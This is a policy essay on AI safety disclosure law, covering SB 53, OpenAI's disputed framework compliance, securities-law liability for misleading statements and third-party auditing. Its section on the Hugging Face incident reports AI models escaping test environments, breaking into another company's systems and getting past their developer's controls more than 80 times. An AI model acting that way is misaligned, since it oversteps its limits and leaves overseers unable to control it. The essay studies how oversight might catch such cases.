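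OpenAI said that Midas had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In its view, a model needed the safeguards only if it could also work independently over long periods, and its tests and experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear. OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, so the public learned how the company understood its promise only once the model was on sale. The attorney general's office would neither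 confirm nor deny an investigation.

SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, and it doesn't clearly excuse a developer that breaks its own framework after honestly misreading it. But a court would still have to decide what the framework required, and ambiguous wording favours the company that wrote it. A law could reduce this problem by requiring promises that outsiders can check, such as a promise not to release a model that scores above a stated level on a named test until the company has taken a named step.

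In May OpenAI published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under the EU code, developers must assess the same four risks, so regulation very probably changed what OpenAI put in writing.

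It is much less clear that regulation changed OpenAI's tests. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the new document explained how its existing practices met the rules.

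A developer with two frameworks can publish a broad promise in one and follow the other. A law could prevent this by making each company name a single binding framework and write its model reports under the same headings.

### Did developers loosen their promises?

If the law requires a company to keep its voluntary promises, the company might withdraw them. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version added regular public reports on risk but dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if the company couldn't show in advance that its safeguards would be adequate.

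The timing fits the worry about SB 53, but Anthropic gave other reasons, including the difficulty of holding back alone while competitors went ahead. Developers were also loosening their policies before the law existed. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its policy so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Competition could explain both Anthropic's change and OpenAI's.

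Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called SB 53's demands a low floor, because a company can adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed. If the law required a minimum set of promises, developers could not avoid liability by removing promises from their frameworks, but it would also be less of a disclosure law.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

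California's new law, SB 53, reportedly required none of this. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold. The statute's list of critical incidents suggests why. There were no reports of death or injury, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. A lawyer could have argued that the incident fell into the category for deceptive models, since the models had got past OpenAI's controls. But the state would have needed to show that the models used deception against OpenAI, and that this deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

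SB 53 requires prompt notice mainly after people are hurt. An escape that hurts nobody may be the most useful kind of incident to report, because developers can learn from it before a similar one does harm.

OpenAI had opposed the 2024 bill and declined to support SB 53 until Newsom signed it, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California for a stronger law that would cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The legislative session was nearly over, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time. In November *Trust but Verify* still listed fuller incident reporting among the things California needed to arrange.

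OpenAI also changed what it did. The Next Web reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs and other research continued. OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security, because it judged that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

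Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives for wanting a stronger law. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new monitoring rules would burden smaller rivals and could form a "moat" around OpenAI, though he thought such protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often couldn't absorb compliance costs.

### Regulators used other laws

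Officials responded to the incident without relying on an SB 53 notice. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to keep its records and to stop prompting models to attempt advanced cyberattacks in internal tests until it could show it could do so safely. They cited consumer-protection and privacy law, and took their account of the facts from OpenAI's public statement, Hugging Face's technical report and the press.

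California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

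The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. The unfair-competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still be part of the case. There is no public sign so far that California has fined a developer under SB 53.

Private groups have also used developers' warnings against them in court. In November several nonprofits sued to restrain five AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus on how much harm a catastrophic incident could cause. Candid warnings can therefore give outsiders some of the evidence they need to act, but this use of them may also lead other companies' lawyers to make future disclosures less candid.

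### How much of this was due to disclosure?

SB 53's incident notice can't have caused OpenAI's pause, because the state says the incident triggered no notice. The law may have helped indirectly, since a large developer that ignores its own framework has risked a penalty since January, and OpenAI slowed Astra after the model reached the highest cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI first published that framework in 2023, when it was voluntary, and a $1 million fine would be trivial compared with the delays the company described.

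The incident itself is a better explanation. OpenAI had discovered that its models could attack third parties, and California alleges that the models also compromised the company's own systems. Any developer would have had reason to stop and repair its test environment. OpenAI also faced angry officials in at least fifteen states and the prospect of tougher laws.

Publicity probably added to that pressure, since the attorneys general relied on public accounts. OpenAI's disclosure was legally voluntary, but the company had little chance of keeping the incident secret. Hugging Face had detected the attack and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

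A disclosure law matters most when the victim notices nothing. A deadline that runs from discovery is then of little use unless the developer is also monitoring for incidents, so OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring addresses a real gap, whatever the company's motives. OpenAI's wording would also have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring that anyone be hurt.

A law could go further by requiring developers to warn the affected organization and a regulator within 72 hours whenever a model gets into somebody else's systems. It could also require developers to publish, every three months, a count of all the times they lost control of a model in testing. A developer that monitored badly would report too few, so each count would need to include a description of the monitoring. Under such a law, staff, customers and rivals could have learned of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control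 from its regular reports instead of from a lawsuit.

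## Setting liability for false, empty and missing statements

A developer that had to publish how often it lost control of its models could report a number it knew was too low, warn only that its models "may behave unexpectedly" when they already had, or say nothing. US securities law punishes the false number most readily and silence least. Anyone designing a disclosure rule has to consider all three together, because a company penalized for one can switch to another.

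### False claims about what AI can do

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia claimed to use clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies were "about to make it big" but had no such capability. It also found that Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

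The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) shows in more detail how investigators prove such a case. Presto sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, and claimed in five registration statements that it eliminated human order-taking. But workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order on the original version, and about 70% of orders on a later one. Presto also reported that over 95% of orders needed no intervention, counting only intervention by restaurant staff. The SEC had internal messages in which executives worried about this, including one who objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". To show that the claims mattered to investors, the SEC cited an analyst who covered the shares and hadn't known how much of the work people did.

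The SEC didn't have to prove that Presto meant to deceive, because negligence is enough under one of the provisions it used. It also faulted Presto for having no process for checking its filings, which left nobody formally responsible for their accuracy. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) described the settlement as non-monetary, and Presto paid nothing after the SEC took its finances into account. A fine does little to deter a company that is running out of money, which is one reason to make executives liable too.

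Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate, faces civil and criminal charges. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* recounts the government's allegations that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI completed purchases "without human intervention" and succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The government alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero", that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the rate. He has pleaded not guilty, and his may be the first AI-washing case to reach trial. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company that invented results for its AI fraud detector, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Quinn Emanuel also lists an April 2026 indictment of officers of a company that claimed to sell AI-driven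 automation, but the alleged lies concerned the company's finances.

These companies exaggerated what their technology could do. None of the cases involved a false claim about safety, so California's suit over OpenAI's safety promises is an important test. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped.

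Whether a company ignored those signs or missed them could decide a case under some laws. A shareholder suing for securities fraud must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. California's unfair-competition law generally requires no proof of intent, so it may suit a regulator who can show that the monitoring failed but not that anyone knew.

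### Proof in the greenwashing cases

Greenwashing means false or exaggerated environmental claims. Blass, Kelly and colleagues (2024) note in *SEC Fines Two Investment Advisers for “AI Washing”* that lawyers expected the SEC's greenwashing cases to serve as a model for AI cases. The main greenwashing cases, including three that Australia's securities regulator won against fund managers, relied on different kinds of proof.

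| Company | Claim | Proof | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vale, a Brazilian mining company | Independent audits certified its dams as stable | A dam collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people; the SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated the audits | $55.9 million (2023) |
| DWS, a German fund manager | It followed a stated policy on environmental and social factors when investing | The SEC compared the policy with what the US business did | $19 million (2023) |
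| Mercer Super, an Australian pension fund | Its "Sustainable Plus" options excluded alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels | The options held shares in such companies | A$11.3 million (2024) |
| Vanguard's Australian arm | It screened a bond fund against ethical criteria | About 74% of the fund by value had no such screening | A$12.9 million (2024) |
| Active Super, an Australian pension fund | It had eliminated investments such as gambling and tobacco | The fund still held them | A$10.5 million (2025) |

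The Australian regulator had the easiest job, because whether a fund owns shares in a casino is a yes-or-no question. The closest AI equivalent would be a claim such as "an outside team tested every model before release", which a regulator could check against a list of releases and contracts.

The DWS case is closer to that of a developer that publishes a safety framework and then doesn't follow it. DWS could have avoided the charge by promising less. A former head of sustainability had publicly questioned its claims, and outsiders would probably have struggled to spot the problem without her.

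The Vale case shows the danger of waiting until harm occurs to prove that a disclosure was false. Vale's $55.9 million settlement with the SEC was less than 1% of the roughly $7 billion it agreed to pay in Brazil for the damage. Liability for the disaster gave Vale a far larger financial reason to repair the dam than liability for its statements, and even that didn't prevent the collapse.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

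A company can mislead investors with a sentence that contains nothing false. In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside apps for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its existing risk factors, which warned that such privacy problems could occur, had not materially changed.

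In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let shareholders sue Alphabet over those reports. It reasoned that a company may mislead investors by warning that a risk "could" arise when it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The Ninth Circuit went further in the Facebook case. *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling* (Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault, 2026) recounts how Facebook warned that improper access to user data "could harm our reputation". The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. Facebook argued that its warning concerned harm to the business, which had not yet happened. In 2023 the court held that the warning could still be misleading, because the improper access had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without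 ruling on it. Facebook had also paid the SEC $100 million over its disclosures, and the Federal Trade Commission had imposed a $5 billion penalty over the underlying privacy failures.

Both rulings only let the shareholders continue their suits. Other courts have been more forgiving. In a 2015 case against Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future, from which a reader shouldn't infer anything about the present.

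A listed Californian developer that had lost control of models dozens of times would therefore take a legal risk by writing only that its models "could evade our controls". A disclosure rule could settle the matter more cheaply than a lawsuit by requiring developers to state, for each risk they name, how many times, if any, the event happened in the past year.

### When the company says nothing

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a company that had left a risk out of its filings. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. An international shipping rule due in 2020 threatened demand for that fuel, but Macquarie's filings didn't discuss the rule. When the company announced in 2018 that it had lost storage business, its shares fell by about 41%. The investment fund Moab sued, arguing that SEC rules required Macquarie to report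 trends it knew about.

The court ruled unanimously for Macquarie. Investors can't sue over a "pure omission" under Rule 10b-5(b), the provision on misleading statements that shareholders use most. They can sue over a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. In the court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert, but not if he says nothing about it.

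Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon. If its annual report states that it "tests all models for biological risks" and omits the result, shareholders could argue that this was a half-truth. If the report doesn't mention testing at all, they would have a much weaker case. The ruling therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to delete the sentence about testing.

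The SEC can still act against a listed company that leaves out required information. Investors can also sue under section 11 of the Securities Act over a registration statement, such as a Form S-1, that omits a fact the rules required. Shareholders therefore have less power to punish omissions in the annual reports that follow.

A safety law can avoid the problem by penalizing the omission itself, as SB 53 does for large developers. The British slavery law has no such penalty.

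### Why the lists of warnings keep growing

Another part of securities law encourages companies to write too much. Since 1995 a safe harbour has protected listed companies from private suits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they label the forecasts as forward-looking and include "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make them wrong. Several appeals courts have held that this protection applies even if managers knew the forecast was false. Judges can also dismiss a suit under an older doctrine, "bespeaks caution", if the company gave adequate warnings.

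These protections encourage lawyers to keep adding warnings. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would lead to a $50 million claim if the company hadn't mentioned it. A short paragraph saves the company an expected $50,000 for perhaps an hour's work. Readers have more text to get through, but nobody fines the company for including a useless paragraph. Courts sometimes reject boilerplate as not "meaningful", but that gives lawyers a reason to add detail as well as warnings.

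Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) cites a count by Deloitte and the University of Southern California, in which the average S&P 500 company's risk section grew from a little over 12 pages in 2020 to almost 14 four years later.

The safe harbour covers only forecasts, so even extensive warnings wouldn't protect an AI developer that lied about a test it had already run. It also doesn't apply to initial public offerings or to suits by the SEC.

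### The SEC chairman's ideas for shorter risk factors

SEC Chair Paul Atkins wants to reduce the incentive to write long lists of risk factors. He explains this most fully in a speech he gave on 17 February 2026, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*. Atkins was an SEC commissioner in 2005, when the agency extended risk factors to annual reports, and he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". A 2020 rule required companies to summarize any risk factor section over 15 pages, but many kept the long section and added the summary.

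He suggested two changes. One was a shared list of risks that apply to most companies, such as new legislation or natural disasters. The SEC or the company itself would publish the list outside the annual report, and companies could refer to it instead of repeating it. The other was a new safe harbour that would protect a company from liability for failing to disclose how a publicized event might affect it, provided the event was reasonably likely to affect most companies.

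Companies and investors largely disagreed in the responses reported by Bloomberg Government. The US Chamber of Commerce supported a safe harbour for events that affect most companies. Nasdaq wanted the rules to state that risk factors cover only future risks, which could curb suits like those against Alphabet and Facebook. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued that when a risk is widespread, investors most need to know how exposed each company is and what it plans to do. The Californian pension fund CalPERS agreed that boilerplate doesn't help investors, but opposed replacing company-specific disclosure with a shared list.

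Lawyers raised further difficulties. Foley & Lardner point out in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* that courts would have to decide what was "reasonably likely to affect most companies", and might disagree. Jenkins (2026) notes in *Disclosure Reform* that the SEC can protect companies only from claims under securities law, so companies may keep writing warnings to guard against other suits. Ormsbee and colleagues, who represent investors, object that asking what worries management would move the materiality test away from the reasonable investor. They also ask whether Facebook's warning about data misuse would have counted as a general risk. By late April Atkins had not formally proposed either change.

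Most large companies now mention AI risk, so AI could plausibly end up on the shared list. It would do little harm if a retailer then dropped a stock paragraph about chatbots, but a frontier developer might drop the only account of how its own models could cause a disaster. Norges Bank's argument applies especially to frontier developers, because they are a source of the risk as well as exposed to it. The SEC could prevent that loss by not letting the list or the safe harbour cover any risk that a company's own products create.

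### How large a penalty would have to be

The invented safety measure shows what a penalty would need to achieve. The measure costs the developer $200 million and spares it $100 million in expected losses, a net private cost of $100 million. A developer that claims to have the measure without buying it therefore saves $100 million. A misleading claim stops being worthwhile only if:

chance of exposure × total loss if exposed > $100 million

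The total loss includes fines, damages, legal costs and lost customers. A $1 million fine can't change the decision by itself, even if exposure is certain. The total loss must exceed $1 billion if the chance of exposure is 10%, and $10 billion if the chance is 1%. A loss the size of Alphabet's $350 million settlement would be enough only if the chance of exposure were above about 29%.

Penalties that grow with the company come closer to deterring misleading statements. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover also applies when a developer gives regulators misleading information. For a company with $40 billion of turnover, the maximum is $1.2 billion, or an expected fine of up to $120 million if the chance of exposure is 10%.

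How a court counts violations can matter more than the fine for each one. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh, California courts imposed only $1,250 per violation, but counted about 240,000 violations, for a total of $302 million. A law that fines a developer $1 million per violation should therefore state whether a false sentence in a safety report counts once, once for each model, or once for each day it stays online.

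A larger fine for lying doesn't stop the developer from writing something empty, such as "we maintain robust safeguards". The next table compares its options, assuming a 10% chance that a lie is discovered. Each option without the measure includes the $100 million expected loss from an incident. Admitting that it lacks the measure adds an expected $120 million, because there is an 80% chance that readers react and cost the developer $150 million. The empty statement adds nothing, assuming readers don't treat vagueness as bad news.

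| What the developer does | Expected cost if an exposed lie costs $500 million | Expected cost if an exposed lie costs $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the measure and reports it | $200 million | $200 million |
| Admits it has not bought the measure | $220 million | $220 million |
| Falsely claims to have bought it | $150 million | $300 million |
| Writes an empty statement | $100 million | $100 million |

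The empty statement is cheapest in both columns, so quadrupling the cost of an exposed lie doesn't change what the developer does. If the law instead requires a yes or no answer, the developer lies under the smaller penalty and buys the measure under the larger one. In this example, the rule gets the developer to buy the measure only if it combines a specific question with a heavy penalty for a false answer.

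### The chance of exposure

Regulators have rarely challenged what large companies say about AI. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026), written by economists at the Brattle Group, counted 23 AI-related actions that the SEC had brought in federal court since 2000. Only three were against public companies, all of them small. Nobody knows how many false claims companies made, so the count can't be converted into a probability, but it gives little reason to assume that a large developer making a false claim faces even a 10% chance of an SEC action.

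The SEC is also bringing fewer cases overall. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 583 in fiscal year 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. The SEC (2026) reports that it obtained $343 million in civil penalties in fiscal year 2026, about a third of the loss that a single developer would have to face in the example at a 10% chance of exposure. Its leaders say that case counts are not the best measure of success.

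In October 2026, the enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Prentice that his main concern with AI companies was accurate disclosure of "material information", and that "enforcement will be present" where companies failed to provide it. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that his lawyers are looking for companies that don't properly disclose their use of AI. Woodcock was talking about protecting investors, so his remarks give little reassurance about harm to outsiders that wouldn't much affect the share price.

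Shareholders, the SEC and insiders can all raise the chance of exposure. Quinn Emanuel counted 16 shareholder class actions over AI in 2025. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to detect anomalies in filings sooner. Insiders are probably the best source on safety claims, because they know which tests took place. The SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in fiscal year 2026. It normally pays them 10% to 30% of the money collected, but only if the sanctions exceed $1 million. A state that copied this formula into a law with a $1 million maximum fine could never pay a reward for a single violation.

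Executives may also fear personal liability more than a fine that shareholders will pay. Two-thirds of the SEC's standalone cases in fiscal year 2026 included charges against at least one person. A disclosure law could use that fear by requiring a named executive to certify each factual answer, although Britain's experience with directors' signatures suggests that a signature achieves little without a penalty.

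### What companies write after a crackdown

Presto's filings became more accurate after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it named the supplier whose technology it had presented as its own, and disclosed that human agents helped take orders. In November it reported that over 70% of orders needed their help. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing its newest version, and that people handled every order at most of the others. By then investors had a usable description of the product. But the SEC found that a year later Presto still lacked proper procedures for checking its filings, so the company corrected particular statements under investigation faster than it changed how it produced them.

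Canada offers a warning about laws that punish unsupported claims but don't require companies to make any. In June 2024 it amended its Competition Act so that companies must be able to support environmental claims about their business using an "internationally recognized methodology". A company that can't do so risks a penalty of up to C$10 million or three times the benefit it gained, whichever is greater. If the benefit can't be calculated, 3% of the company's worldwide revenue replaces the tripled benefit.

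Companies reacted before regulators had fined anyone. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers that had advertised its plans to reach net-zero emissions, removed the content from its website and blamed uncertainty about how officials would apply the law. Several of its members also took down environmental material. In 2025 Royal Bank of Canada dropped its target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance and cited the law when it declined to publish some of its climate measures.

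The deletions probably removed some greenwashing, but they may also have removed honest statements that were expensive to prove, and readers can't tell the two apart. Deleting a web page also doesn't reduce a company's emissions. The Canadian government seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since it proposed in November 2025 to remove some of the new provisions, including the requirement for an internationally recognized method.

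AI developers can respond in the same way wherever disclosure is voluntary or a law lets them choose their own promises. A mandatory question removes that option, provided the law also treats an omission as a violation. This rule should be comparatively easy to enforce, because anyone can see that an answer is missing. Since omissions would almost certainly be caught, the penalty needn't run to billions. In the invented example, a fine of $1 million for each day without an answer would match the developer's $100 million saving after 100 days.

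The law also needs to protect developers that answer honestly and turn out to be wrong. A developer may report that a model failed to help with a weapon in 200 hours of testing, and someone may later find a way to make it help. If the developer faced the same penalty as a liar, its lawyers would try to keep the answer as vague as the law allowed. A safe harbour limited to factual answers that include the test method and its known weaknesses would protect honest developers without protecting those that give only general warnings.

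## Deciding who checks the disclosure

A developer that reports 200 hours of testing may have done 20. A heavy penalty for the false figure deters nobody unless someone can find out, and readers of the published report usually can't. Assurance, an outside party's check that a disclosure is accurate, makes exposure more likely. A government can leave disclosures unchecked, have a regulator review them, require companies to hire an auditor, or send in an outside evaluator with access to internal data.

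| Check | Who usually pays | What the checker can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Only the published text | Only leaks, lawsuits or disasters expose a false statement |
| Review by a regulator | Taxpayers or industry fees | The text and the company's answers to questions | Staff rarely see the underlying tests |
| Paid auditor | The company | The company's records, and sometimes the auditor's own measurements | The auditor wants the company's next contract |
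| Outside evaluator with internal data | Donors, a government or the company | Records, unpublished reports and staff | The company controls access and often publication |

Companies sometimes volunteer unflattering facts even when nobody checks their reports. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for some contractor chats for about eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the report moderately reassuring overall, presuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it" (*Anthropic Risk Report*), but readers can't test that presumption from the published text alone.

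### Letters from the SEC

A letter from SEC staff to one company about a thin disclosure can change what its competitors write. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) found that companies that had received no letter about their risk factors changed that text more in the following year if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the leader, they also wrote more about their own circumstances, which the study measured by removing much of the text that was general or common to the industry. Companies that became more specific were then less likely to receive a letter about their own risk factors.

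Auditors may help spread the lesson. Bills et al. found spillover among companies in the same industry that shared an audit office, including in their footnotes on goodwill, the premium a company pays when it buys another business.

Frontier AI ought to suit this kind of review because it has so few developers that each one's lawyers could easily read every letter the others receive. If SEC staff asked one listed developer how often its models had got past its controls in the past year, the others might add their own figures before being asked.

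But Brown and colleagues measured changes in text, and a company can make its risk factors more specific without running any more tests. SEC staff also start from what the company chose to write. They can ask it to explain a sentence, but they may never learn of a test result that the company leaves out of both its filing and its reply. California officials enforcing SB 53 are in a similar position.

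### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

An auditor can visit a company and take measurements, but may not report them honestly if the company pays for the audit. The best evidence comes from an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat has made plants with high pollution potential commission a yearly audit. The plants in the experiment hired private auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions on three visits and send the results to the regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample.

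Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of the plants in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
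- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The improvement came from the new terms rather than from better auditors, because the result was similar when comparing audits by firms that worked under both systems at once.

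Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking past about 8 of every 100 others. This result doesn't depend on the auditors' reports, because the researchers measured pollution in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because Gujarat's regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits of AI developers would achieve less if nobody had the power to act on them.

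The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. A plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor might still want a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

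Repeating only a fifth of the measurements can still deter a developer from lying. In the invented example of the $200 million safety measure, a developer saves $100 million by falsely claiming to have bought it. Suppose an auditor repeats each reported test with a probability of one in five, and a repeat always exposes a false result. If the developer has to fake one result, the chance of exposure is 20%, and the lie becomes unprofitable once exposure would cost more than $500 million. If it has to fake five, the chance that the auditor repeats at least one of them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the threshold falls to about $149 million. Spot checks therefore work better when a law requires many specific results than when it requires one overall verdict.

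### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois's annual independent audits of large frontier developers begin in 2028, but it is unclear what standard the auditors will apply. The auditors in Gujarat compared a reading with a legal limit, and financial auditors compare accounts with detailed rules, such as when to count a sale. Frontier AI safety has no comparable agreed rules.

An auditor could check whether the developer's published statements are accurate, whether it followed its own safety framework, or whether the framework is good enough. A developer could pass the first two checks and fail the third if, for example, its framework promises only that managers will "consider" extra safeguards before releasing a dangerous model. The managers could hold a ten-minute meeting, decide against the safeguards and report this truthfully, and the developer would still have followed its framework.

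Auditors may also struggle to tell whether a developer followed its framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which safeguards OpenAI's framework required. An auditor would have had to choose between their interpretations, and an auditor paid by OpenAI would have had a reason to choose OpenAI's. Having auditors judge whether the framework itself is good enough would protect the public better, but private auditors would then be setting safety rules that the legislature had not set.

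Illinois could reasonably begin by having auditors check the disclosure's factual accuracy against test logs, contracts and release dates. It could also have them list every promise too vague to audit. A developer would have some reason to rewrite its framework if half of it appeared on that list.

If developers choose and pay their own auditors, Illinois will start with the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The conflict of interest could be even worse, because so few companies will need these audits that losing one client could cost an auditor much of its income. A state office could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a charge on developers, much as New York will make developers help fund the office that oversees them. But random assignment needs several competent firms, and people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them often work for the companies that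 build them.

### Anthropic's claim about the speed of its research

Anthropic published its August risk report on the 14th, covering the period to 15 July. It wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold at a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if capabilities advance as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

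METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says Anthropic was less sure in that version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

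On 5 November the evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But it thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

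An auditor or a regulator might well have accepted Anthropic's public sentence. An auditor who compared it with the figure could have passed it as accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. A regulator with only the public report would have had no reason to question it. METR could object because it had both versions and saw that Anthropic had left its doubts out of the public one. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

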